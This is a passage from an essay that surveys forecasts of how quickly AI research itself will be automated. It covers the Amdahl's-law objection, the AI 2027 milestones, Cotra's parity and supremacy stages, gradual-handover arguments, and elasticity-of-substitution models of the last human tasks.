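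Tacit knowledge may also make some research tasks hard to automate. Researchers publish papers and code, but they seldom write down the ideas they dropped after a day or why a chart looked wrong to them. A model trained on the published record therefore gets the conclusions without most of the decisions behind them. A commenter on Newman's post suggested that AI could learn from research logs and interviews with staff, but noted that it would be competing with a larger body of experience, much of it unspoken and spread across many people.

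An older version of this argument has already failed. In 2013, Frey and Osborne predicted that computers would take over only work for which programmers could plan explicitly for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recounts how later systems disproved this by learning from data instead of explicit rules. Unwritten rules are therefore not much of a barrier where there are plenty of examples. The argument still applies to skills that leave few examples, but there are probably fewer and fewer of these inside AI companies, because researchers who work through AI agents record many of their decisions as they go.

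New tasks may also appear as old ones are automated. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. Few people knew how much good environments would matter until they helped train models that reason at length. Such bottlenecks are hard to list in advance because they aren't yet slowing any work.

The threshold model can include this. Suppose that with each year of progress AI automates half of the work people still do, but progress also creates new work, equal to 2% of the total, that people have to do at first. Starting from 10%, the human share falls to 7%, then 5.5%, and eventually settles at 4%, which limits the speedup to a factor of 25. Feedback doesn't lower this floor, because faster research speeds up both automation and the creation of new tasks. The weak point is the assumption that people have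 to do the new work at first, since an AI that can already do almost every existing task might do the new ones as soon as they appear.

The last candidate is learning on the job. A model can use information it is given, such as a manual or the results of yesterday's experiment, but it gains deep new skills mainly when its developer trains the next version. Suppose a new line of research requires five lessons, each building on the one before. A person who needs three months for each lesson finishes in 15 months. An AI that can learn only one lesson with each new version, released every four months, takes 20 months, even if it thinks a hundred times as fast.

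In 2023 Cotra rated AI well below humans at this kind of learning, but thought it could partly compensate by writing down what it had learned and looking it up later. This seems more promising for facts and procedures than for judgement, which people find hard to write down. If the obstacle is real, it could slow research even after AI has replaced the last human researcher, because AI would not do the work much faster. But a method that let models learn quickly from experience would help with every task of this kind at once, so the long tail would end abruptly.

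### Hofstadter's law

Someone who doubts every specific mechanism might still expect delays on general grounds. Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for the law itself. Newman applied it to AI 2027 and also cited the programmers' 90–90 rule that the first 90% of the code takes 90% of the time and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%.

Erdil and Cotra had already told Kokotajlo that his forecast left little room for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo answered that the law describes the planning fallacy, the habit of imagining a series of steps and overlooking what could go wrong with each. He argued that it therefore applies to forecasts made that way, not to those that extend a measured trend. Nobody halves the slope of decades of steady improvement in computer chips to allow for it, for example. He said he had already applied the law to what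 he imagined. He could easily picture AI replacing remote workers by 2025, so he doubled the wait and arrived at 2027.

He is right about the planning fallacy, but trends can bend for other reasons. Erdil points out that the revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, or ten times in all, but has doubled at most twice since 2000 after inflation. It is also unclear which trend to extend, because no benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work, or all AI research. AI 2027 extrapolated RE-Bench scores up to the estimated level of the best human coders, and then estimated, gap by gap, how long it would take to get from there to real work at an AI company. The second part covers the last few percent of tasks, and it is a list of imagined steps, the kind of forecast to which Kokotajlo agrees the law applies.

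The record of recent forecasts weighs against this. One of AI 2027's authors told Newman that his median date for human-level AI had moved from about 2060 to 2031 in three years. Allowing for Hofstadter's law would therefore have made his earlier forecast worse. Newman conceded that a history of underestimating AI was a good reason to discount the law, or perhaps even to reverse it. Forecasts of practical use had a more mixed record. Cotra said in 2023 that useful products had arrived about two years later than she had pictured, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had underestimated the tedious work of turning a capable model into something people could rely on.

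Newman's explanation was that recent progress had been fast and had also revealed how much detail remained to be worked out, so the goal was further off than people had thought. He acknowledged that he had no real evidence for this beyond the gap between benchmark scores and practical use. Without a way to measure how much work remains, the same explanation would fit any amount of progress.

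## The case that the remaining tasks fall together

Newman pictured the remaining research tasks as separate obstacles, but people who expect automation to finish quickly think most of them are hard for the same reason. Choosing an experiment, interpreting a messy result and rescuing a failing training run all involve working on a vague problem for a long time and noticing when the work is going wrong. An AI that can't do this will fail at all three, but once it learns to, it should soon manage nearly all the other tasks too.

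Greenblatt stated this view most plainly, in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He expected full automation to "hit everywhere all around the same time", apart from vision and physical tasks. He argued that to match the best AI researchers, an AI would probably have to match people at most basic mental skills, including learning from few examples. It could then quickly learn whatever else the job required. He excluded vision because he thought processing video might be harder than almost anything else.

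He also doubted Newman's suggestion that developers would need many experts from other fields, except perhaps to obtain data. A machine-learning researcher doesn't have to be a great novelist to make a model write better fiction. In the same discussion, Lifland expected automation to be less uneven than Newman did. He thought research taste was the key skill and that it carried over fairly well between fields, though he agreed that expertise helps.

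### The AI 2027 milestones

Much of the argument with Newman depended on definitions. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided the path to superintelligence into four milestones. They estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI, with a fixed number of researchers and no extra computing power. They then estimated how much AI at each milestone would speed up research on software, meaning algorithms and data.

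| Milestone | What the AI can do | Unassisted time to the next milestone (median) | Speed of software research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's share of AI research | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years | 5× |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best AI researcher's whole job | 19 years | 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | 95 years | 250× |
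| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best person | | 2,000× |

A superhuman coder writes and runs experiments but doesn't have to decide which ones to run. On average it finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and 5% of the company's computing power can run 30 such agents for every human researcher. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job, including research taste.

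This standard leaves little room for a weak skill. Suppose a job takes the best researcher 100 hours, so the AI has to finish it in three hours and 20 minutes. If the AI does 3% of the work at human speed, that part takes three hours, and it has to do the other 97 hours of work in 20 minutes, nearly 300 times as fast as a person. If it does 4% at human speed, it can't meet the standard. One of the forecast's authors told Greenblatt that a superhuman researcher could be worse than people at some activities, but not at many of them and not by much.

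A long tail would therefore show up in the time needed to reach the milestone. For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four possibilities:

- The first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one (15% likely, no extra time).
- It lacks some skills, and teaching them takes new training environments but no more computing power than the coder needed (25%, about two years).
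- Teaching the missing skills would take substantially more computing power unless algorithms improved (30%, about five years).
- The gap is a scientific problem, for example because research requires learning from far less data than existing methods can manage (30%, about five years).

They estimate that the last two could take as long as 15 years. Together, the four possibilities give a median of 3.4 years of work without AI. With AI's help, the median in their simulation falls to 0.3 years, or about four months, which implies that the work goes around 11 times faster on average.

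Newman objected to the speedups because he had read "AI researcher" more narrowly. He accepted that the broad definition answers his objection, so the remaining disagreement is about how long the step takes. He still thought the speedups were too large for an AI that did only a typical machine-learning researcher's work.

The result depends heavily on the 3.4-year figure. If the step takes 20 years of unassisted work, it would take 1.8 years with an 11-fold speedup from AI, or almost seven if the speedup along the way is only threefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and Newman pointed out that many of the guesses build on one another.

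Lifland also preferred to treat data collection separately from the milestones. By that standard, a company could have a superhuman AI researcher while people were still recruiting experts and checking the data they produced. Newman would count that work as AI research that had yet to be automated.

### The argument in four steps

The case for a quick finish is strongest as a chain of four claims:

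1. Long, valuable tasks lack checkable intermediate results, even when someone can check the final result. An AI that can do them must therefore have general judgement.
2. That judgement carries over to the residual tasks.
3. Developers direct effort, data and staff to whatever is left.
4. Automated researchers work on the residual tasks themselves.

The claims can fail separately. If judgement carries over poorly, for example, developers may still be able to train the missing skills directly, but the last tasks will take longer to automate.

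### What long coding projects require

Suppose a company asks an AI to rebuild a data system over three months. The new system must give the same results in half the time, which is a clear final test. But before then, the AI makes hundreds of decisions that nobody scores, such as which part to rewrite first, whether an odd result is a bug, and when to give up on a design. The goal may also be vaguer than the test suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of secure, clean code that does what the scientist in charge intended. If developers can train an AI to write such code, they have already found a way to teach something that is hard to grade.

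In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, recorded in 2026, Lifland said that an AI has to break a problem down, tell whether it is making progress, notice its mistakes and switch approaches when necessary. He thought that a task that takes a person five minutes often requires many skills that a one-minute task doesn't, while a 500-year task requires few that a 100-year task doesn't. At that length, nearly all the difficulty is in staying on course, and an AI that can do this on one long project can probably do it on others.

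However, an AI may be able to finish a long coding project without much judgement. If the final test is reliable and easy to run, it can try a thousand designs and keep whichever passes. A researcher choosing a direction for the next three months can't do that. In the trial by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, agents managed the engineering but not the research, which suggests that an AI can have one ability without the other. The trial lasted only six days, much less than the projects Lifland had in mind, so his claim could still hold for work lasting months. Even so, the result makes success at long engineering tasks weaker evidence of judgement than it first appears.

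### Whether judgement carries over

In 2023, even Erdil, who expected a long tail, found it hard to imagine an AI that could run an AI company without being generally capable. In *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo described a future in which AI was "basically doing all the work by itself" at its developer. Erdil said that if he saw this happen, he would be 95% confident of general AI by 2027, up from 30% one stage earlier in the story. Cotra read the same description differently, and could imagine AI doing the technical research on its own while people still managed it.

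Research could require general ability and still take decades to automate, as Erdil believes. The last tasks will be automated soon after coding only if the judgement that AI learns from coding is useful in those tasks too. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave only a 15% chance that it would carry over so well that no further work was needed. One reason they thought this possible was Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as seeing and walking, have often been harder for machines than things people find difficult. Forecasters are therefore poor at guessing which skills AI will learn last, and coding might be among them. Kokotajlo and Lifland also suggested that great engineers and great scientists might share the same habits of work and differ mainly in what they know.

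In the other 85% of cases, they expected AI to need more training or new methods before it could do research as well as it could code. Their forecast of a short gap therefore depends much more on developers closing it quickly than on coding skills transferring to research automatically.

Newer evidence suggests that research taste isn't as far behind coding as they assumed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead discuss preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI for research taste. Anthropic's Opus 5 performed about as well as human experts, and the evaluation led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. But its tasks have verifiable answers, and Newman was concerned about tasks that don't. Benchmark scores in different subjects also tend to rise together, though few benchmarks cover open-ended research.

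### Moving effort to what is left

Developers put the most effort into the problems that matter most to them, and each remaining task matters more as fewer are left. Suppose a developer divides its effort to automate research equally among ten tasks. Once AI can do nine of them, the tenth can get ten times as much effort as before. If that task was hard to automate mainly because few people had worked on it, it may be automated soon afterward.

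Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested several exercises for teaching research skills to an AI. It could reproduce a published paper, try to beat the best existing result on a problem, or predict the outcome of an experiment. A model whose training data ended six months ago could also predict which research directions have succeeded since then. This last exercise partly avoids the slow feedback that makes research taste hard to train, because the developer already knows the answers and can grade thousands of predictions in a day.

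Such exercises can only score ideas that somebody has tried. If researchers neglected a good idea, there is no recorded result that could be used to reward a model for choosing it. A model trained this way might become excellent at predicting what the field will find but be no better than its researchers at finding something they would have missed. Such a model could still be good enough to replace most of those researchers.

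Extra effort also helps less if the remaining problem is scientific. Ten teams can build ten sets of exercises at once, but they may all need the same missing idea. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people would take years rather than decades to solve such a problem, given how many similar barriers researchers had overcome in the previous ten years.

Lifland told AXRP that spending on computing power and the number of researchers were growing too fast for that pace to last into the 2030s. If the last tasks still haven't been automated by then, developers will have less new computing power and fewer new researchers to direct at them. This is one reason his forecasts include a substantial chance of much later dates, even though he thinks a quick finish is quite likely.

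### Letting AI do the remaining research

In 2023 Cotra expected that a good deal of tedious work would separate an AI that looked like a capable engineer from one that greatly sped up research. Kokotajlo replied that by the time AI could do a remote engineer's job, it could also do most of this tedious work. The same idea explains why 3.4 years of work would take only four months in his forecast with Lifland. Superhuman coders would help build the superhuman researcher, which would take over more of the work as it improved.

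AI coders alone can't do all of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that these coders would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because people would still wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next. Lifland recalled that in a later version of the model, even unlimited coding labour made research only about 15 times faster.

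Newman also argued that if AI chooses bad experiments, running thousands of fast copies produces bad experiments faster, and that people might have to judge the AI's attempts at the skill it was supposed to learn. Greenblatt answered that an AI at the superhuman researcher milestone would do the ten hardest tasks 30 times as fast as people, even if it did them no better. That answer applies only once AI has reached the milestone.

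Before the milestone, AI can help most with work that already resembles coding, such as building training environments and checking them for errors, and least with work where nobody can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. So the argument that AI will automate its own remaining weaknesses works well for skills that people know how to grade, but much less well for others.

Even a skill that AI can teach itself takes time to spread. In their August 2026 update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began to account for the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, which somewhat slowed the rapid progress they forecast. Halstead also allowed for unforeseen steps that have to happen one after another. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between the automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything.

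### Kokotajlo's "one day"

In a comment on the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo wrote that the gap between AI being able to do 99% of AI research and actually doing it would be "approximately one day", unless somebody deliberately slowed things down.

The remark is about how long a company would take to hand the work over to AI. By the time AI can do 99% of research, its developer will already be using AI for most of it. When a better model finishes training, the company can run it in the same software as the old one. Kokotajlo expected the rest of the economy to take longer, because there would be too little computing power to replace everyone, employers would be slow to lay people off, and many jobs would need robots that nobody had built yet. A commenter objected that no business changes in a day. Required human approvals could cause delays even at an AI company.

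The comment gives no estimate of how long it will be before the last 1% can be automated. Someone could agree with Kokotajlo about the one-day handover and still expect people to do that 1% for years.

### The 2026 forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier during 2026. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected one in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress substantially (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

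They changed their minds after METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This is good evidence that AI research is being automated faster than they had expected, but much weaker evidence about the last tasks. By Amdahl's law, AI could produce a speedup of 1.7 by doing as little as 41% of the work, so the figure is consistent with the last tasks taking either a short or a long time to automate.

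The forecasters' model includes a setting for whether coding tasks become automatable nearly all at once or in a long tail, but they have no direct measurements of the hardest tasks. In their preferred version, they estimate the rest of the automation curve from how fast AI's help with coding is growing today. They also assume that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, because they think it's unrealistic that people would stay better at some of them forever.

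The definition of the main milestone has also become looser. In November, Lifland and colleagues said that a company has a superhuman AI researcher roughly when it would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. An AI with a serious weakness could pass this test. Suppose a project would take the human team 100 hours, and AI does 95 hours' worth of the work 100 times as fast but takes twice as long on the rest. The AI alone would finish in 11 hours, so the company would choose it over the human team. People and AI together would finish in six, because people could do the last part in five hours instead of ten, so the speed of human work would still limit the company's research after it had reached the milestone.

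Under the 2025 definition, any long tail of tasks had to be automated before an AI counted as a superhuman researcher, but under the newer one, some of those tasks could be automated afterwards. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would therefore be strong evidence against some tasks taking decades to automate, but it wouldn't by itself show that the last few percent had been automated.

Before the later updates, Lifland told AXRP that his median time from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years. But he also gave about a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten.

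The disagreement with Erdil has narrowed too. He and Kokotajlo spoke again in November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

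## The case for a gradual but short handover

A third group expects people to hand AI research over to AI systems within a few years, in steps small enough that no single one greatly changes the pace of research. Because research tasks vary in difficulty, they don't expect the last ones to be automated all at once. But AI speeds up research as it takes on more of the work, so they expect the later stages of the handover to be quick.

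### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra divided the handover into three milestones in a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She asked what would happen to a field if everyone in it stopped working. In every major industry so far, output would fall to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters have greatly increased what farmers produce, but they would stand idle without anyone to run them.

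- At adequacy, AI makes some progress without people, however slowly.
- At parity, losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people.
- At supremacy, progress would speed up without people, because working with them costs more than they contribute. Cotra's example is chess.

In early 2026 she thought AI research was close to adequacy but probably not there yet. She expected AI agents working alone to get badly stuck within weeks, though she wouldn't have been shocked to be wrong. The date of adequacy would be hard to spot, since no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. She guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The last interval is the shortest because at parity a developer would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

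People can still be far better than AI at important tasks when AI reaches parity. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours. AI does 90 hours' worth of it in three hours, and people do the rest in ten, so together they finish in 13. AI's time alone would depend on how slow it is at the last tenth of the work.

Two thresholds for full automation also fall between parity and supremacy. Cotra's is met when removing a company's technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. Greenblatt puts the figure at about 5% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay on AI's progress in software engineering (SWE).

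| Milestone | Time limit for AI doing the whole project alone | Time limit for AI on the last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 hours | 97 hours |
| Full automation (Cotra) | 17.3 hours | 14.3 hours |
| Full automation (Greenblatt) | 13.7 hours | 10.7 hours |
| Supremacy | 13 hours | 10 hours |

In this example, AI reaches parity while it is still almost ten times slower than people at the last tenth of the work. To reach supremacy, it has to become ten times faster at the hardest tasks, and Cotra allows a year for this. At parity, people and AI together work 7.7 times as fast as people alone. At that pace, reducing the human share from 10% to 1% would take about five months with the threshold model's exponential tail, but more than two years with its power-law tail, before counting any further speedup. So a year is plausible if the hardest tasks are only somewhat harder than the rest,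 but too short if they are much harder.

Companies may also hand over tasks before AI does them well, because extra labour can partly make up for weak judgement. When Greenblatt tried to automate small AI safety projects, the AI's poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. He often got around it by having the AI do a project much more thoroughly than a person would, including a lot of low-value work. The system could then complete fairly simple research that would take a person from a day to a few weeks.

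Extra attempts can make up for poor choices of experiment only when they are cheap, and a company can't do a hundred large training runs. In early 2026, Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from matching top experts at getting the most out of expensive experiments, assuming it kept improving at that skill at the same rate. The later P-Zero results suggest that AI's research taste has improved faster than that, at least on questions with checkable answers.

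### Why the published dates look further apart

A table of forecast dates can make the handover look longer than the forecaster expects it to be. Suppose parity is equally likely to take one, two or ten years, and the next milestone is equally likely to take one, two or ten years more. The median for each stage is two years, but the median for reaching the second milestone is 11 years, because at least one of the stages is more likely than not to take ten. Subtracting the first median date from the second suggests a gap of nine years, when the median gap is two.

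Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, put his median dates for research parity and for AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every cognitive task about 3.5 years apart. But his median for the time between them was about 1.75 years if parity came before 2035. He also gave a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and about a 26% chance of full automation by then, so he thinks full automation will very probably come before 2029 if parity does.

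### Why software research would go first

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined what would make the handover sudden or gradual in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025). The paper, which Forethought describes as a rough research note, compares three ways AI can help improve AI.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Tasks | Data for training AI to do them |
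|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | Less varied, all on computers | Plentiful online and from the company's own experts |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and build up a stock of chips | More varied, all on computers | Much less online |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | Varied and mostly physical | Developers have to collect it in the physical world |

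AI will probably learn different kinds of task at different times, so a field with more varied tasks should take longer to automate. Developers can train AI sooner on work that people have already recorded, and long tasks produce new data slowly. AI should take over software research faster than chip work because software tasks are less varied, better recorded and shorter. A large advance in software could then shorten the delays in chip work, so automation there might start late and move quickly.

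Forethought times the handover from the point where adding 1% more AI workers raises the pace of progress a tenth as much as adding 1% more people, to the point where it raises it nine tenths as much. It calls both points arbitrary. The end point is also well short of full automation, because extra people would still be slightly more useful than extra AI. The analysis is therefore more informative about how AI comes to do much of the research than about how it takes over the last few percent.

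The three-month training time limits how fast the last few percent of tasks can be automated. With full feedback, the threshold model's exponential tail took seven weeks, less than one training run. That could happen only if most of the improvement came from quicker changes to finished models, such as fine-tuning.

But even slow training can produce large steps. If research is running at ten times the human pace and a new model comes out every three months, each model contains 2.5 years of progress at the human pace. With the exponential tail, one release would reduce the human share from 10% to 1.8%. Researchers at the company would experience a jump, even though the underlying progress was smooth.

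### How much is left for the final step

Greenblatt expects research to keep accelerating until full automation, with no sharp change at the end. For example, AI might already make research four times as fast six months before the last task is automated, and ten times as fast afterwards. People at the company would then see the pace rise by a factor of 2.5 in six months, even though full automation is a tenfold speedup over research done entirely by people. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also predicts that progress will speed up before full automation.

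By then, AI will also have made many of the easiest improvements, and the rest will take more effort. If AI triples the pace of research for a year, the company makes two additional years' worth of discoveries that the fully automated researchers would otherwise have made.

How gradual the handover is affects estimates of how much progress would follow in the first year after full automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* presents a model that gives about a 60% chance of at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Greenblatt thinks this model in effect jumps from no automation to full automation. When he adjusted it to measure the initial speedup against the AI of eight months earlier, he got about 2.5 years' worth of progress in the first year using his inputs.

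That 2026 estimate assumes that AI's improvements to itself don't set off a runaway loop. He also looked at a run of the AI Futures Project's model that narrowly avoids such a loop, and it gave slightly more than two years' worth. One of his earlier estimates, which allowed for a runaway loop, had a median of about five years' worth and a one-in-four chance of two or less.

Better AI does more research, which makes AI better again, but this loop can speed up research without making it accelerate indefinitely. If each improvement leads to another half as large, a 10% gain brings a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20%. More generally, if each improvement is k times as large as the one before, the loop multiplies the initial gain by 1/(1 − k), as long as k is below 1. If k is above 1, each gain is larger than the last and progress keeps accelerating.

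Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* combines this loop with growth in the number and quality of AI researchers. With his best-guess inputs, full automation raises the pace of software progress to 3.3 times today's. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, AI as a whole progresses a little more than twice as fast.

Davidson's result is close to Greenblatt's but only weakly confirms it, because Davidson built the calculator in response to Greenblatt's argument and both rely on guesses about the same few quantities. Greenblatt also warns that computing power may be growing more slowly by the time AI automates research, in which case the speedup would start from a lower base.

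### Constant pressure on research tasks

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), the researcher Daniel Paleka gives another reason to expect a smooth handover. ("Takeoff" means a rapid rise in what AI can do.) Every leading developer is trying to automate its own research, so it would be odd if many easy gains remained. Any delay in automating research is probably due to real difficulty.

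Developers can also automate research tasks one at a time. Writing code from instructions, running experiments and spotting anomalies in data take up much of a researcher's day. Companies can record their own staff doing these tasks and train AI on the records. Paleka thinks this is easier than building an AI that does the whole research process, and it shortens the wait between having an idea and seeing whether it works.

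Paleka expects a year or two in which public models do much worse than they could at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best engineers are working on automating that research. Once developers have automated it, they can turn to other tasks with far more capable AI. A teacher or novelist might therefore see a more abrupt change than an AI researcher, who will have seen research automated task by task.

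Paleka's argument does more to rule out neglected easy gains than to rule out missing ideas. If the last research tasks require a scientific discovery, developers could work hard for years with little result and then automate all of those tasks at once. The effort put into each task may also vary, because developers will shift it to whatever tasks remain. Paleka doesn't claim to know whether automation will stay smooth to the end. He thinks this depends on how much factors other than research come to limit developers.

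### What would count against a gradual handover

People who expect a gradual handover can agree with Newman and Erdil that some tasks are much harder than others, and even that a few will never be automated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the deliberately cautious assumption that AI's share of the work approaches 100% without reaching it. In the median case, that share passes 99% in late 2032. People who expect a gradual handover can also agree with Kokotajlo that AI will soon be good enough at nearly everything, while denying that it will get there in one step.

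Recent measurements fit this view fairly well. The 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues calculated for November 2026 was up from about 1.2-fold in May, a rapid rise but not a sudden switch to full automation. Even their most aggressive August forecast put the chance of reaching 1.7 by then below 4%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same evidence as a sign that AI was multiplying researchers' labour perhaps tenfold. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. A plateau could still begin once a larger share of the work is automated.

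It would be strong evidence for a long tail if several new generations of models got much better at the tasks AI already does while the human hours needed for each project stopped falling, or if five or ten years passed between parity and full automation. In a sudden handover, a company's research would speed up only slightly until one model made its researchers unnecessary, then become several times faster within a few months. Distinguishing that from Greenblatt's prediction requires regular measurements in the year before full automation. Outsiders may not get them, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

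## Whether one unautomated task can hold back all the rest

How much the last human tasks hold research back depends on how well extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. The Amdahl ceiling is the strictest case, because it assumes that research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions.

### A looser ceiling

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, σ is roughly the percentage by which people increase their use of the cheaper input relative to the other. Butter and margarine have a high σ, while left and right shoes have a σ of zero because people need one of each.

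To apply this to research, let r be how much of each task gets done, starting at 1 for every task. Total research output is then

R = (average of r^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0.5 both exponents are −1, so R is 1 divided by the average of 1/r. The less of a task gets done, the more it adds to that average, and a task done in abundance adds almost nothing.

Suppose research consists of 100 equal tasks, and AI takes over 90 of them at unlimited speed.

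1. For each automated task, 1/r is now zero.
2. If people stay at their old tasks, 1/r is still 1 for the other ten. The average is 10/100, or 0.1, so R is 10.
3. If everyone moves to those ten tasks, each gets ten times as much labour and 1/r falls to 0.1. The average is 0.01, so R is 100.

With the same 90% automated, Amdahl's law allows a speedup of only 10. The general formula, when people are free to move, is

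ceiling = (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, proves this for any σ below 1. If people stay where they are, the exponent is −σ/(1 − σ) instead, a version that comes from the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

| σ | 90% automated, people stay put | 90% automated, people move | 99% automated, people move |
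|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 37 | 370 | 130,000 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |

At σ = 0, the whole gain comes from people moving to tasks that have not been automated. The maximum gain grows without bound as σ approaches 1, and there is no maximum when σ is 1 or more.

Assuming that everyone can move to the remaining tasks is optimistic, because a company can't turn all its programmers into people with good research taste. If only half of the people whose tasks AI took over can contribute to the other ten tasks, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 falls from 100 to 55.

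Substitution also makes the last few percent matter more in one respect. Halving the residual share quadruples the ceiling at σ = 0.5, but only doubles the Amdahl ceiling. However, a company with a ceiling of 100 is more likely to hit another limit first, such as how much AI labour it can afford.

### Making up for a weak skill

The AI 2027 forecast gives an example of substitution, which Newman quoted and disputed in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. In the example, an AI is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of two, but research could still go more than twice as fast if the AI chooses much better experiments.

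Suppose a team runs ten experiments a month, and one in ten leads to an improvement. If AI chooses all the experiments, the team has time to run 20 and finds two improvements. If the AI also chooses better, so that three in ten succeed, the team finds six. Running an experiment takes as much work as before, but the team needs fewer of them to find each improvement. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this because it assumes the amount of remaining work is fixed.

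Newman answered that the example treats progress as the product of two factors, how well researchers choose experiments and how fast they run them. Real AI research involves many activities, and overall progress isn't simply the product of progress in each. He granted that excellent choices could make up for some slow work elsewhere, but he thought the slowest step could still hold back a complex process.

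In economic terms, this is a disagreement about the elasticity of substitution, σ. If progress is a product of factors, σ is 1 and there is no ceiling, whereas if research is a chain of required steps, σ is close to zero. Each description probably fits some parts of AI research. Choosing better experiments reduces coding and debugging, but it doesn't shorten a safety evaluation that every new model has to pass.

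Using a single σ for all of research hides this difference. In the example with σ = 0.5 and 90% automation, the ceiling was 100. If nothing else can replace a tenth of the remaining human work, or 1% of the total, people have to spend more than half their time on that 1%, and the ceiling falls to 55. So the argument that AI can work around its weaknesses has to hold for nearly all of them, which was Newman's point.

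*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) defends something close to Amdahl's strict case. In any task, a person has to make some share of the decisions because AI can't infer what they want. People also have to check the results and correct mistakes. A project twice as large therefore takes twice as much human effort, however good the AI is. In Liang's simulations, an AI that can infer 99% of what a person wants reduces human effort from 1.05 units per decision to 0.06, and most of the remaining effort is checking.

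Liang acknowledges that the assumptions largely guarantee this result. Automatic tests could remove much of the checking, and an AI that learned during a project would need less and less direction. The model also leaves out AI that sets its own goals, so it applies better to people directing AI than to a company whose AI decides what to work on next.

### Evidence from the wider economy

Most estimates of σ come from studies of how easily machines replace labour across the economy, which typically find values around 0.5. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between individual tasks should be no higher, because those studies also pick up companies changing which tasks they automate. They point out that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if cheap computing can't make up for a shortage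 of other things.

They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output. With σ at 0.3, they calculated that at least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. The loss is 57% with σ at 0.1 and 134% with σ at 0.5, so in the last case productivity would have fallen. Better machines raised productivity mostly by taking over new tasks.

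The weakest part of the calculation is the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT. In their main estimate, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If automation was half as fast as this estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

They also simulated the future. If automation continues in its historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. Whether people keep 3% of the tasks forever or machines eventually do them all makes no visible difference for the next 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

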